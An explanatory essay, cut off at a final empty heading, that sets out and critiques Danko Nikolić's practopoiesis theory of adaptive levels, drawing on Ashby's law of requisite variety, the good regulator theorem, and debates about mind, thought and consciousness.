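# Practopoiesis: Danko Nikolić's theory of how living systems adapt and how minds arise

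## The paper and the cybernetics it builds on

Practopoiesis is a theory of how living systems adapt to their surroundings and how minds arise from that adaptation. *Practopoiesis* (Nikolić, 2015) describes an organism as a hierarchy of mechanisms in which each level builds and adjusts the one above it. Gene expression builds neurons, plasticity (changes in the connections between neurons) shapes networks, and the activity of those networks produces behaviour. Every level needs its own feedback from the environment. On this account, a human mind takes three steps from one level to the next, and plasticity and neural activity provide only two of them.

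Nikolić, a neuroscientist, wrote *Practopoiesis* alone. When it came out, he worked in Frankfurt at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research and two other institutes, and was affiliated with the psychology department of the University of Zagreb. He asked whether having more than two levels of adaptive mechanisms would make a system's behaviour more intelligent, and how many levels organisms really use. Nikolić (2014) posted the paper as a preprint on arXiv in February 2014. He sent it to the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* that March and revised it in December, and the journal put it online in March 2015.

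The name "practopoiesis" joins the Greek words for action and making, and Nikolić explains it as "creation of actions". It is also a tribute to autopoiesis, the theory of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, in which a living thing is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. From them Nikolić takes the idea that making new structures underlies both an organism's physiology and its mental life. He also draws on the work of W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist and cybernetician, on self-organization. Because galaxies also organize themselves, Nikolić narrows the idea to processes that adapt an organism to new circumstances. For example, among the nerve connections that map the eye onto the brain, the theory covers those that need input from the surroundings to form, but not those that form through rhythms internal to the nervous system.

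### Variety and its limits

Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback, where the effects of a system's actions return to it as input and guide what it does next. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, starts from an organism's survival, which depends on keeping essential variables, such as temperature or blood volume, within limits. A regulator stands between these variables and outside disturbances, and stops the disturbances from pushing them past those limits. A tortoise's shell does this passively, while a fencer without armour does it by watching the opponent and parrying. Good regulation hides the disturbance, so nobody in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell what the weather is like. Ashby therefore describes regulation as blocking the flow of variety, where variety means the number of different states that something can take, or the logarithm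 of that number.

His law of requisite variety sets a limit on how much a regulator can block. Picture a table in which the disturbance picks the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell gives the outcome. Ashby adds one condition, that no outcome occurs twice in the same column. (If the regulator never changed its response, every disturbance would produce a different result.) To get the same outcome again and again, the regulator must then move to a fresh column at each new row. Once it has used every column, it has to let in a second outcome. With *r* rows and *c* columns the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. In logarithms, with D for the disturbances, R for the responses and O for the outcomes:

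V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Suppose there are six disturbances, *d* = 0 to 5, and three responses, *r* = 0, 2 or 4, and the outcome is the remainder when *d* + *r* is divided by 6.

| Disturbance | *r* = 0 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

No column repeats an outcome, so the law applies, and the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below 6/3 = 2. It reaches this limit by steering every even disturbance to 0 and every odd one to 1. It can't reach a single outcome because adding an even number never turns an odd number into an even one. In bits, the minimum variety is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1, which is the variety of two outcomes.

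The limit is a minimum, and a regulator may not reach it. With the responses 0, 1 and 3 in place of 0, 2 and 4, the regulator has just as much variety but cannot reduce the number of outcomes below three. The minimum is lower if the environment itself absorbs some of the disturbance. Where an outcome can occur up to *k* times in a column, Ashby subtracts a further log *k* from the right-hand side. The Principia Cybernetica entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes the same allowance with a constant for buffering, such as the tortoise shell provides.

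Nikolić states the law more loosely, saying that to control a system successfully, the controller must have at least as many states as the system. Ashby counts disturbances rather than the system's states, and he requires a full match only when the regulator must hold a single outcome without help from buffering. A two-state thermostat can control a room with any number of possible temperatures because a range of temperatures is acceptable and the room changes slowly. Ashby also insisted that the law does not depend on experiment, since it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table. The law can rule out some designs for a brain, but it can't be used to determine which design brains have.

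### What Conant and Ashby proved

The second theorem concerns what a regulator must be like, beyond having enough responses. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) uses S for the state of the system, R for the regulator's response and Z for the outcome, which S and R together determine. Each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. The paper calls a regulator optimal when the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, is as low as possible.

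To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator, in the same state, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes more unequal in frequency, would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a function from states to responses.

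In the example above, the function sends states 0 and 1 to response 0, 2 and 3 to response 4, and 4 and 5 to response 2. "Model" here means only that the response depends on the state in a fixed way. The function may give several states the same response, and in some set-ups it could give every state the same response. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result. A regulator that steered the disturbances to outcomes 2 and 5 would score as well as one that steered them to 0 and 1, regardless of which outcomes the organism could survive.

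Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and described all of those as "unnecessarily complex". But they also concluded that there could no longer be any question whether the brain models its environment, and in their abstract they extended this to how the brain must proceed "in learning", although the proof does not involve learning. Nikolić omits both "simplest" and "optimal" when he cites the theorem. His wording, that "any successful control mechanism must be a model" of what it controls, is close to the paper's title.

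John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the proof assumes the regulator receives the exact state of the system, so a device that merely copied its input would count as a model. Even if the regulator instead works from evidence sufficient to determine the state, the theorem shows only that it acts as if it had first worked out the state. The mechanism inside could be quite different. Jonas Moss (2022), in *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, found the main theorem correct but trivial. Alfred Harwood, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extended the result to regulators with incomplete information and to partly random outcomes. He stressed that all these versions concern inputs and outputs and leave the inner structure open. In reply to a reader, he added that they deal with optimal behaviour and do not cover how a regulator learns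 it. This last limit matters most for Nikolić because he sets out to explain how systems learn to control.

### Stronger versions

Wentworth's own repair does require the regulator to store information about the system. Information arrives in two batches, and the regulator must store part of the first before it sees the second, which determines its task. It stores as little as it can while still acting optimally. The tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what the first batch implies about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the stored information is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states given the first batch, which most people would accept as a model. Animals plausibly meet some of the conditions, since they store information for uses they cannot foresee, but they are unlikely to act exactly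 optimally with minimal memory.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), by contrast, assume almost nothing in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Their agent senses only part of its environment, and it counts as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the two never leave once inside. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent senses.

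For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off, and a thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. If the system starts at 19 or 20 degrees with the heater on, or at 21 or 22 with it off, it always stays within those four combinations. So the observer can say that when the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. If the next reading is 21, the thermostat switches the heater off, and the "belief" becomes 21 or 22.

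Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and does its job just by being there. Their theorem lets us attribute a belief even to the doorstop, but one that never changes. Their opposite example is a detective, whose attributed beliefs would track the real progress of a case. They also hold that the model depends partly on the observer, who chooses where the agent's boundary lies and what the agent is supposed to achieve.

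*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces "model" with shared information. It compares the record of what happens with the regulator on and with it off, and measures each record by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If Δ is the number of bits by which the regulator shortens that program, and M is the information the regulator and the world share, then the probability of any particular world-and-regulator pair, given the record, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this ceiling, so a large Δ makes it very unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world. An on/off thermostat passes this test. It would fail the stricter internal model principle of control theory, under which a controller that regulates perfectly must contain a working copy of whatever generates the disturbances. But Ruffini's result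 is again about what a finished regulator contains.

More recent papers still differ on what "model" means. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adopts the formulation of Virgo and colleagues. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) keeps the old slogan for living organisms and treats being a model as a matter of degree, which is probably also the most charitable reading of Nikolić.

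### Where a regulator gets its knowledge

Nikolić has his own term, cybernetic knowledge, for whatever in a component's make-up enables it to act at the right time and in the right way in its environment. He argues that when feedback from the environment guides how an organism builds a structure, building, adapting and acquiring knowledge are a single process, and the new structure becomes a model of the environment. His examples are organisms with the same genes that develop differently in different conditions, and connections between neurons that form through experience. Building from a fixed plan does not count as this kind of process, because it needs no feedback along the way.

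Conant and Ashby's theorem gives this less support than the citation suggests. At best it describes the end state, a regulator whose responses depend in a fixed way on the state of the world. Nikolić doesn't need the theorem, though, because his definition of cybernetic knowledge already implies that a component must suit its environment to work there.

The law of requisite variety supports Nikolić's claim that a regulator needs enough different states, provided that Ashby's conditions hold. It does not justify treating the number of states as a measure of knowledge. A regulator that chose between 0, 2 and 4 by rolling a die would have the same variety as the one in the example, but all six outcomes would turn up. Nikolić is careful when he calls a sufficient number of states a precondition for storing knowledge, but less careful when he relates the total amount of knowledge in a system to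 the number of states it can assume.

Nikolić claims to add to cybernetics an account of how systems come to know what to control and how. Ashby had already partly addressed this question. He takes the regulator as given for several chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and then asks what made it. He treats making something as communication from the maker to the thing made, and his examples include genes that determine the form of a heart and one part of a brain that sets the connections in another. The maker has to supply enough selection to narrow the many possible machines down to one. It can do so in stages, and other sources, including chance, can supply what it lacks. By this reasoning, genes that carry too little information to specify a whole brain need another source of selection, and feedback from the environment is an obvious candidate.

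Ashby had already proposed that one mechanism can design another, and had given a way to measure how much designing it does. Nikolić turns this idea into a theory of organisms by adding requirements that neither theorem contains. Each level must get its own feedback from the environment, and a level that gets feedback only from inside the system does not count as separate. The knowledge at each level must also be a special case of more general knowledge at the level below. Nikolić calls the step from general to specific knowledge a traverse, and he holds that a system with more traverses can produce more varied behaviour from fewer resources. These claims need their own arguments and evidence.

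## How one level of adaptation builds the next

According to Nikolić, a practopoietic system has three characteristics. First, it consists of monitor-and-act units, components that detect a condition, act on it and register the effect, such as neurons or the machinery that makes proteins from genes. Second, these units form a hierarchy that Nikolić calls poietic, because lower units build higher ones instead of merely sending them signals. Once built, a higher unit can work on its own for a time. Third, each level has its own feedback from the environment. For example, the neurons of the knee-jerk reflex and the gene-expression machinery that built the reflex respond to different information.

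There are few levels because each one needs its own feedback from the environment. A cell makes a protein in many stages, but on Nikolić's account the environment can't redirect the process once it has begun, so all the stages belong to one level. Two neurons that act on each other also share a level, since neither controls the other for long. Even a neuron in the spinal cord and one in the cortex are at the same level because neither builds the other, although anatomists place the cortex higher.

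Here, a component is "higher" than the components it depends on for its existence and guidance, so a low level can still be powerful. Nikolić compares this to a company, where the chief executive has the most decision-making power but the joint work of all the employees is the higher form of organisation. Genes likewise strongly influence behaviour but lie below it. Lower levels are also more general. A genome suits conditions that a species has met over a long stretch of evolution, while a body suits the surroundings in which one animal grew up. The animal's nerve connections serve it across many sights and sounds, but their electrical activity reflects only what is happening now.

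Each traverse is one step up this scale, using feedback from the environment to produce either more specific knowledge at the level above or an action. In *Adaptive traverse*, a page on his website, Nikolić treats the number of traverses as an indicator of a system's total capacity to adapt. A system always has one more level than it has traverses, because the top level acts on the environment and builds nothing above itself.

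From this Nikolić concludes that every skill we learn and every fact we memorise is a specific form of general knowledge in our genes. *The Adaptive Traverse*, a post on the blog of the research organisation Sapien Labs, gives the example that human DNA leads babies to pay attention to people who are speaking, so that they can learn the language. The genes supply a way of learning and limit what a child could learn, but whether the child ends up speaking Croatian or Japanese depends on the people nearby.

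### Building upward, correcting through the environment

Suppose an animal's diet lacks certain nutrients. The shortage activates some of its genes, which cause plastic changes in the nervous system. These changes alter the animal's behaviour so that it finds the missing nutrients, and once the shortage is over, the genes become inactive again. Nikolić calls this loop the practopoietic cycle of causation. Within the animal, each level builds the next, from genes to nerves to behaviour, but the correction comes from outside, through what the animal eats.

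The loop has to pass through behaviour because the usefulness of a change at a lower level can't be tested until the animal acts on it. A mechanism that skipped the higher levels and acted directly on the environment might be faster, but it would lose the adaptability that those levels provide.

The cycle starts with "downward pressure for adjustment", which arises when the higher levels fail to remove a signal that has indicated a need for action in the past. An animal might first respond to cold by looking for shelter. If the cold keeps affecting its metabolism, changes in gene expression give it thicker fur. The signal usually doesn't indicate how to solve the problem, so the lower level has to make a change, test it and perhaps try another. If there is no time for this, the system is under what Nikolić calls stress, and some of its functions suffer.

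Correction returns through the environment, but the last part of its route lies inside the body. A shortage of nutrients, for example, reaches the genes through the animal's blood and cells. In 2015 Nikolić allowed for such effects, which he called "trickle-down information". They may start or stop building at a lower level, but they don't do the building. His later restatement of the theory, Sapien Labs' *Fundamentals of Biological Intelligence*, has a stricter rule. If unit A creates unit B, B can have no part in creating A, and cannot act on A or send it information. Taken literally, this is false in every living cell, since proteins copy, repair and read the DNA that encodes them. The 2015 version is more plausible, because proteins copy the DNA sequence but don't normally determine what it is.

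### Systems with zero, one and two traverses

A T0-system has no traverses. Bones, books and knives are examples, if they are part of a larger adaptive system. A book can contain a lot of knowledge, but it can't rewrite itself when the world changes.

A T1-system has one traverse and controls something outside itself. Nikolić gives the example of a thermostat with a fixed rule:

output = (target − input)/3

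If the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 35, the output is −5, which means the room needs cooling. The rule that produces this output is the general knowledge, at the level called top-1 ("top minus one"), and the −5 is the specific knowledge, at the top. Reflexes and the mechanisms that regulate body temperature and blood sugar are also T1-systems.

A T2-system can also change its own rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is 5 degrees outside and the room loses one unit of heat for every 6 degrees of difference between inside and outside. Under the rule above, the room settles at 15 degrees, where heating equals heat loss, instead of reaching 20. A second mechanism could detect this lasting shortfall and reduce the divisor. Halving it to 1.5 would bring the room to 17 degrees, and further cuts would bring it closer to 20. The system now has three levels: the method for changing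 the divisor (top-2), the rule with its present divisor (top-1) and the current heating (top). Nikolić imagines a more ambitious version that develops the thermostat itself from a thermometer, a heating pad and some learning rules.

Nikolić's main biological illustration is a hypothetical neuron that learns to form a reflex. The neuron keeps or strengthens a connection if its output is quickly followed by the disappearance of its input, as would happen if a movement removed the cause of an irritation. Otherwise it weakens or drops the connection and forms another. At first the neuron's output has no effect on its input. Then it may form a connection that makes the input stronger, which it also drops. Eventually it forms one that removes the input, and the reflex is complete. The same rule can repair the reflex later, for example by strengthening a connection when the muscle is tired. If an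 irritation happened to stop by itself, the rule would reinforce a useless connection, but further trials would tend to correct the mistake.

According to Nikolić, a T2-system can learn efficiently for only one kind of situation at a time. It has to overwrite its old rules to learn new ones, so he thinks a mind needs a third traverse.

### Evolution and the shielding of knowledge

Evolution is the lowest traverse that Nikolić finds in biology. It belongs to a species and not to any one animal, and it makes up the first step of this sequence:

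| Mechanism | What it produces | Feedback from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The genome | Which individuals reproduce |
| Gene expression and plasticity | The anatomy of the nervous system | Whether behaviour meets the organism's needs |
| Neural activity | Behaviour | What the senses register from moment to moment |

With these three traverses, an evolving species of T2 individuals is a T3-system. Nikolić holds that individual animals have a further traverse between plasticity and neural activity, which makes them T3-systems, so he counts an evolving species of such animals as T4. He knows of no T5-system. It would need either a mechanism that controls how evolution works or technology on which all of a species' actions depended.

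For the hierarchy to work, lower levels must change less readily than higher ones. Nikolić calls this protection of the lower levels "knowledge shielding". For example, one cold night should not change an animal's genome, and learning to swim should not make a person forget how to walk. He models the idea on the "central dogma" of the molecular biologist Francis Crick, which he summarises as the principle that information can pass from DNA to proteins but not back. *Knowledge shielding*, another page on his website, extends this principle to all levels of an organism, including the immune and nervous systems.

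Crick's principle concerns only the sequence of building blocks in DNA, RNA and proteins, and doesn't prevent events in the body from affecting how cells use their genes. The immune system is an awkward example because some immune cells mutate their own antibody genes during an infection. Nikolić could reply that inherited genes direct this process and that the mutations do not reach eggs or sperm. He acknowledged in 2015 that much less was known about how memories are shielded in the nervous system, so the principle is a hypothesis there.

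He also uses shielding to explain why Darwin was right about inheritance and Lamarck was wrong. If animals passed on whatever they acquired in their own lifetimes, a few generations without a certain predator could erase the knowledge of how to escape it. This is a good reason to expect natural selection to favour a stable genome. It does not show, as Nikolić claims, that Lamarckian inheritance must be rare. A species could also protect old knowledge if acquired traits became heritable only after many generations of the same experience. (Darwin himself accepted some inheritance of acquired traits. August Weismann later argued for a strict barrier between the body and the reproductive cells.)

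Epigenetic inheritance weakens the barrier without removing it. Chemical marks on DNA and some small RNA molecules affect which genes are active, and parents can pass some of these effects on. In plants and nematode worms, the effects can last for several generations. Mammals erase most of the marks between generations, and biologists disagree about how many are passed on. So a parent's circumstances can influence how its descendants use their genes. But the DNA sequence stays the same and many of the effects fade, so the species keeps what it has accumulated through evolution.

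### Does another traverse save variety?

The main argument for extra traverses is that they reduce the variety a system has to store. A system with one traverse has to store in advance what to do in every situation. With another traverse, it can store a few general rules and work out the rest as it goes. Nikolić calls this "variety relief", but he does not calculate how much variety a traverse saves.

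Suppose an animal may find itself in any of 1,000 environments. In each one it meets the same 8 inputs, and each input has one right response out of 4, which varies between environments without any pattern. Specifying one of 4 responses takes 2 bits, so specifying the responses to all 8 inputs takes 16 bits. A fixed controller that stores the responses for every environment therefore needs 16,000 bits, and some way of recognising which environment it is in.

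A learner needs to store only 16 bits for its current responses, plus a short rule for switching to the next response to an input after an error. It makes at most three errors per input before it finds the right response, which adds up to at most 24 errors in a new environment, or 12 on average if every response is equally likely to be right. The learner could also cope with an environment outside the original 1,000, since it can reach any of the 65,536 possible sets of responses.

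The saving can be large, but the learner makes errors because it has to get the missing information from feedback. If a single error can be fatal, as with a poisonous food, the fixed controller is better. The learner also needs each environment to last. If every input occurs only twice before the environment changes, the learner gets 10 of its 16 responses wrong on average, hardly better than the 12 it would get wrong by guessing. Nikolić argues that an extra traverse is more useful when the world is less predictable over short periods, but in this example the second traverse becomes less useful as the changes speed up. To defend his claim, he has to rely on a third traverse that keeps old solutions available.

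The saving also depends on the responses having no simple pattern. If a short formula gave the right response in all 1,000 environments, a fixed controller could store the formula instead of the table. Nikolić classes a pocket calculator as a T1-system, and a calculator can multiply numbers without storing every possible product. He argues that no T1-system could cope with real life because the possible situations may outnumber the atoms in the universe. That rules out storing a separate response for each situation, but not a fixed system with good general rules. A second traverse is necessary when the right rules vary from place to place, as the rules of language do, and neither evolution nor an engineer could build them in beforehand.

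### The problem of counting traverses

In a 2014 blog post, Nikolić compared the traverse to the bit, as a quantity for comparing very different systems. He gave a book zero traverses, an ordinary computer one, an AI system two and a human three. But the count depends on where we draw the system's boundary. He accepts this, noting that when we study a single organ, the other organs become part of its environment. In his account, gene expression is a T1-system when excess tryptophan, an amino acid, stops a cell from making more of it, but the lower half of a T2-system when it supervises an organ. Counts can still be compared if the systems have the same kind of boundary, but the theory does not determine which kind to use.

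Nikolić's treatment of learning in neural networks is harder to defend. He draws backpropagation, which adjusts the connections in an artificial network according to the errors in its output, as a second traverse. Yet he says that Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, is generally not enough to add one. He argues that the relative timing of two neurons' signals probably carries little information about the environment, and that the Hebbian rule can't change itself when circumstances make it unsuitable.

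The second reason would exclude too much. Standard backpropagation doesn't change its own rule either, and by Nikolić's definition the lowest level of a T2-system is always fixed. The first reason works better if it means that Hebbian learning detects which signals occur together but not whether the resulting behaviour succeeded. Backpropagation and the reflex-building neuron would then count as second traverses, but Hebbian learning alone would not.

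In 2015 Nikolić knew of no engineered T2-system that was rich in variety, and his examples of existing ones were simple devices such as cruise control. This seems to conflict with his diagram of backpropagation, since artificial networks can be very large. He explains that he means variety at the lower traverse, and backpropagation is a short rule however large the network. But elsewhere he praises artificial networks because a small set of learning rules can produce a huge number of different input–output functions. We can't decide whether a short rule is a strength or a deficiency without knowing how much variety each level should have.

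The paper provides no way to measure this. Nikolić gives the sizes of whole genomes, about 750 megabytes for humans and 1.3 for a very simple bacterium, and draws larger or smaller circles for the variety at each level, without explaining how to calculate their size. Biologists would need such a measure to count an organism's levels, because he counts only those that account for most of its variety and accepts that parts of it may have deeper hierarchies. He leaves open whether metaplasticity, in which the plasticity rules themselves change, adds another level. Cells can also regulate some of the stages between gene and protein that he treats as a single level, for instance by splicing the same RNA in different ways. Two biologists who agree on all the facts about an animal could therefore still count different numbers of traverses.

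## The third traverse and the explanation of mind

Nikolić argues for a third traverse by elimination. One traverse is too few because there are too many situations to store a response for each, and two are too few because learning to deal with a new situation overwrites what was learned for the old one. People cope with a vast range of situations and return to familiar ones without relearning how to deal with them, so he concludes that they must have a third traverse.

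In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, Nikolić (2015) tries to quantify the first step. He assumes that a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each stores 4.6 bits, or about 24 distinguishable states. Multiplying 24 by 10¹⁴ gives him about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states for the whole brain. He then calculates that an English speaker who knows 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives can form about 2 × 10¹¹ sentences of the type noun–verb–noun, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ if each noun also gets an adjective. He concludes that a brain relying on its synapses alone could not tell most five-word sentences apart.

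The calculation adds the states of separate synapses when it should multiply them. Two synapses have 24 × 24 = 576 joint states, not 48, and the whole brain has 24 to the power of 10¹⁴. A unique label for each of the 2 × 10¹⁸ sentences needs only 61 bits. The comparison makes sense only if the brain works like a giant lookup table, with a separate template for every sentence. Nikolić does describe perception as matching inputs against stored templates, but a brain that stores words and rules for combining them doesn't need a template for each sentence.

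The second step is stronger. An artificial network that learns one set of examples and then another tends to lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic interference. Nikolić notes that mixing the two sets during training avoids this, but that situations in real life don't come conveniently mixed. People forget too, so the difference is one of degree, but a driver who spends a month in a country where traffic keeps to the other side doesn't need new lessons after coming home.

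### Rebuilding what was once known

Nikolić calls the extra traverse anapoiesis, from the Greek for "again" and "making". A T3-system keeps general knowledge at level top-2, in a store he calls the ideatheca, or place for concepts. It uses this store to rebuild, at top-1, the specific knowledge it needs now. A small hint from the environment can start the process, and further feedback corrects the result. If repeated attempts fail, the pressure for adjustment reaches top-3, where slower mechanisms change the ideatheca itself.

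Nikolić illustrates this with the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which clinicians use to assess how flexibly people think. The participant matches cards to reference cards by colour, shape or number of items. The tester doesn't explain which property counts and says only whether each match is correct. From time to time, the tester changes the rule without warning.

| Level | What it holds | In the card test |
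|---|---|---|
| top | Behaviour and current activity | Placing this card |
| top-1 | The mechanism now producing behaviour | The rule in use |
| top-2 | Stored general knowledge (the ideatheca) | All the sorting rules the person knows |
| top-3 | Rules for learning general knowledge | Ways of discovering a new sorting rule |

In the ordinary test, participants already know how to match red with red, so they only need to switch between rules they know. Nikolić accepts that a T2-system can do this, and computer models had done it by 2015. But programmers had either written the rules into those models or trained the models on them beforehand. He argues that the programmers were doing what the missing third traverse would have done.

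He therefore proposes a harder version with unfamiliar rules, in which a green reference card might go with red cards, or three items with a square. The standard test has four reference cards that differ in all three properties. If a rule uses one property and matches each of its four values to a different reference card, there are 3 × 24 = 72 possible rules, only three of them familiar. A programmer could list all 72. But if the 64 different cards can be sorted into four piles in any way, there are 4⁶⁴ rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to list. A participant would have to find the rule by trial and error and add it to the ideatheca, but could then switch back to it quickly.

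Suppose the animal with 1,000 possible environments has met 50 of them. It can store all 50 sets of responses in 800 bits, at 16 bits each. Six yes-or-no cues are enough to pick out the right set, since they can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. By comparison, a learner with two traverses would make up to 24 errors each time it returned to an environment it had met before. If there are no separate cues, the animal can use the results of its own trials. When the responses follow no pattern, a correct one rules out about three quarters of the stored sets and a wrong one about a quarter.

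This supports Nikolić's claim that another traverse helps in a fast-changing world, but the benefit depends on situations recurring. The learner with two traverses got 10 of 16 responses wrong because the environment changed too soon. An animal that read six cues on arrival would get all 16 right if it had been in that environment before. If it were equally likely to end up in any of the 1,000 environments, it would arrive in a familiar one only one time in 20.

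### Thinking as adaptation

Nikolić uses anapoiesis to explain much of what psychologists study. The psychologist George Miller noticed in 1956 that people can remember a longer string of letters if it contains familiar groups such as IBM, FBI and KGB. On Nikolić's account, they rebuild these groups in working memory (top-1) from long-term memory (top-2). People apply concepts in the same way, as when a driver fits general rules of the road to a situation that has never occurred before. Expectations also have to change quickly. A hedgehog that leaves its shelter, crosses open ground and enters a wood needs different expectations every few steps, and it can reactivate them faster than it could learn them again.

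These examples fit the theory but hardly test it. In most theories of memory, long-term knowledge can shape what a person holds in mind, and Miller's result does not show whether this requires a separate traverse. Nikolić also cites his own experiments with the neuroscientist Wolf Singer, in which long-term memory for visual patterns improved steadily with the time people spent processing them in working memory. He takes this as a sign that anapoiesis puts pressure on the mechanisms at top-3. But anyone who thinks longer study improves memory would expect the same result.

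Nikolić's account of reasoning centres on abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inference to a best guess. An animal that sees a shape in the grass might guess that it is a predator, look again to test the guess, and replace it if it is wrong. Nikolić is inconsistent about how many traverses this takes. He writes that a T2-system is enough in principle if its store of knowledge is large, but his table of abilities lists abduction only for T3-systems. He also says that understanding requires "at least a T2-system" and, a few sentences later, that it requires a full T3-system. The most sensible reading is that two traverses are enough to use a rich ideatheca, but a third is needed to acquire one. A T2-system could then make abductions and understand things using knowledge that somebody else had installed.

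Nikolić concludes from this, "A thought is an adaptation." He contrasts thought with computation in a narrow sense, where a system turns its inputs into symbols, works on them in isolation and always gets the same output from the same input. In his account, feedback shapes a thought as it forms, and the thought changes the network that will produce the next action. On his website, he compares thinking to changing the parameters of a set of equations. A new percept, idea or decision arises when the change tips the system into a different pattern of behaviour.

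The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because mathematicians can always treat a changing parameter as one more variable in a larger set of equations, and a computer can run the larger set. The difference therefore comes down to how fast each part changes and what feedback it gets. People can also think with very little feedback, for instance when they do mental arithmetic in the dark. Nikolić's theory can accommodate such cases because it allows anapoiesis to work towards sub-goals without producing visible behaviour. But then at least some steps in a train of thought happen without outside feedback, and it is unclear how much feedback an adaptation needs to count as a thought.

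### Is a third traverse necessary?

A T2-system can avoid forgetting by treating the situation as part of the input. The 50 familiar environments, with 8 inputs each, make 400 cases, and a single set of rules can cover them all in the same 800 bits. Rules for the woods then don't overwrite rules for open ground. But when the current input doesn't reveal the situation, the system has to work it out from what has just happened.

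Recurrent neural networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, can learn to do this. In a typical experiment, researchers train such a network on many pairs of simulated slot machines with different chances of paying out. At each step the network receives its last choice and the resulting reward. The researchers then freeze all the connections and give the network a new pair. It tries both machines and comes to favour the better one, although only its activity can change. Training has in effect given the network a second, faster way of learning.

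By Nikolić's own rules, the recurrent network has two traverses, yet it does something for which he says two are not enough. He holds that neurons acting on each other share a level, and he uses this rule to deny that the higher areas of the cortex could supply anapoiesis. The units of a recurrent network also act on each other, so they share a level too. Nikolić could reply that this faster learning is itself a middle traverse, since it uses its own feedback and produces knowledge about the present situation, but that would conflict with his rule.

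Replay also weakens the argument from forgetting. A network that stores some old examples, or learns to generate similar ones, can mix them with new examples during training, providing a mixture that real life does not. The brains of rats and people also reactivate patterns from earlier experience during rest and sleep, which may serve a similar purpose. Replay takes time and storage, and it only reduces forgetting. A dedicated mechanism for rebuilding old knowledge could well be more efficient, and evolution may have favoured one. That would be a good reason to look for such a mechanism in the brain, but it would not prove that a mind must have one.

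### Can a thought move a body?

Philosophers call it downward causation when a whole affects its parts, or a mind its body. The idea is puzzling if the mind supervenes on the body, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Nikolić proposes to replace supervenience with creation. A protein's work supervenes on the protein's own atoms, but not on those of the DNA and cellular machinery, which are separate things that created the protein earlier. He holds that the levels of an organism are related in the same way. Because he places the mind one level below behaviour, a thought that leads to an action is a case of upward causation.

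The practopoietic cycle of causation explains how behaviour can affect genes through the environment. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion problem is different. Suppose that a decision makes someone's arm move. The decision supervenes on a state of the brain at that moment, and that brain state is already a sufficient cause of the movement, so the decision seems redundant as a cause. Unless the movement has two complete causes, either the decision has no effect or it is nothing over and above the brain state.

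Kim asks about the relation between a thought and the matter that makes it up at the same moment. Nikolić's creation relates one component to another over time, so to this extent he addresses a different question. He says that a protein's function supervenes on its atoms, and a thought at top-1 presumably supervenes on the cells that embody it, so Kim's problem arises again there.

Nikolić's claim that a thought is an adaptation could be developed into an answer. If a particular thought is identical to a particular physical adjustment in the brain, it causes whatever the adjustment causes, and the two do not compete as causes. Since he also wants to allow for machines that think, he can't identify thought in general with a process found only in neurons. He would have to define thought by its role and identify each thought with whatever plays that role in a given system. Many philosophers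 have defended views of this kind, which do not depend on a hierarchy of traverses.

### Awareness and experience

Nikolić explains awareness by the constant arrival of new sensations during anapoiesis. The system has to fit all of them into its picture of the present, including those unrelated to its task. A hunting animal, for example, takes in the sound of a stream. If the sound changes because a predator has stepped into the water, the animal can notice, give up the hunt and look for shelter. Nikolić adds that continuous guessing and correcting makes a system "effectively conscious". On his website, he says that people are conscious and machines are not because people interact with the world while they think.

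The stream example explains why an animal would benefit from having information ready for use, which the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. Block distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to hear the stream. The example does not explain why hearing should feel like anything. Constant adjustment also seems to be the wrong way to separate conscious from unconscious processes. The body constantly adjusts its posture and pupil size without awareness, while dreams are vivid although the sleeper takes in little from outside. Nikolić could answer that posture control lacks a rich ideatheca, and that dreams reuse a system built by contact with the world. Even then, he would at best have explained which systems are conscious, not why they are.

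The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* makes the related point that a brain stays active after a conversation ends, whereas ChatGPT stops until the next message. This difference is real, but an engineer could easily remove it by feeding a model continuous sensor readings. Few people would take that alone as proof that the model had begun to feel.

### The Chinese room and strong AI

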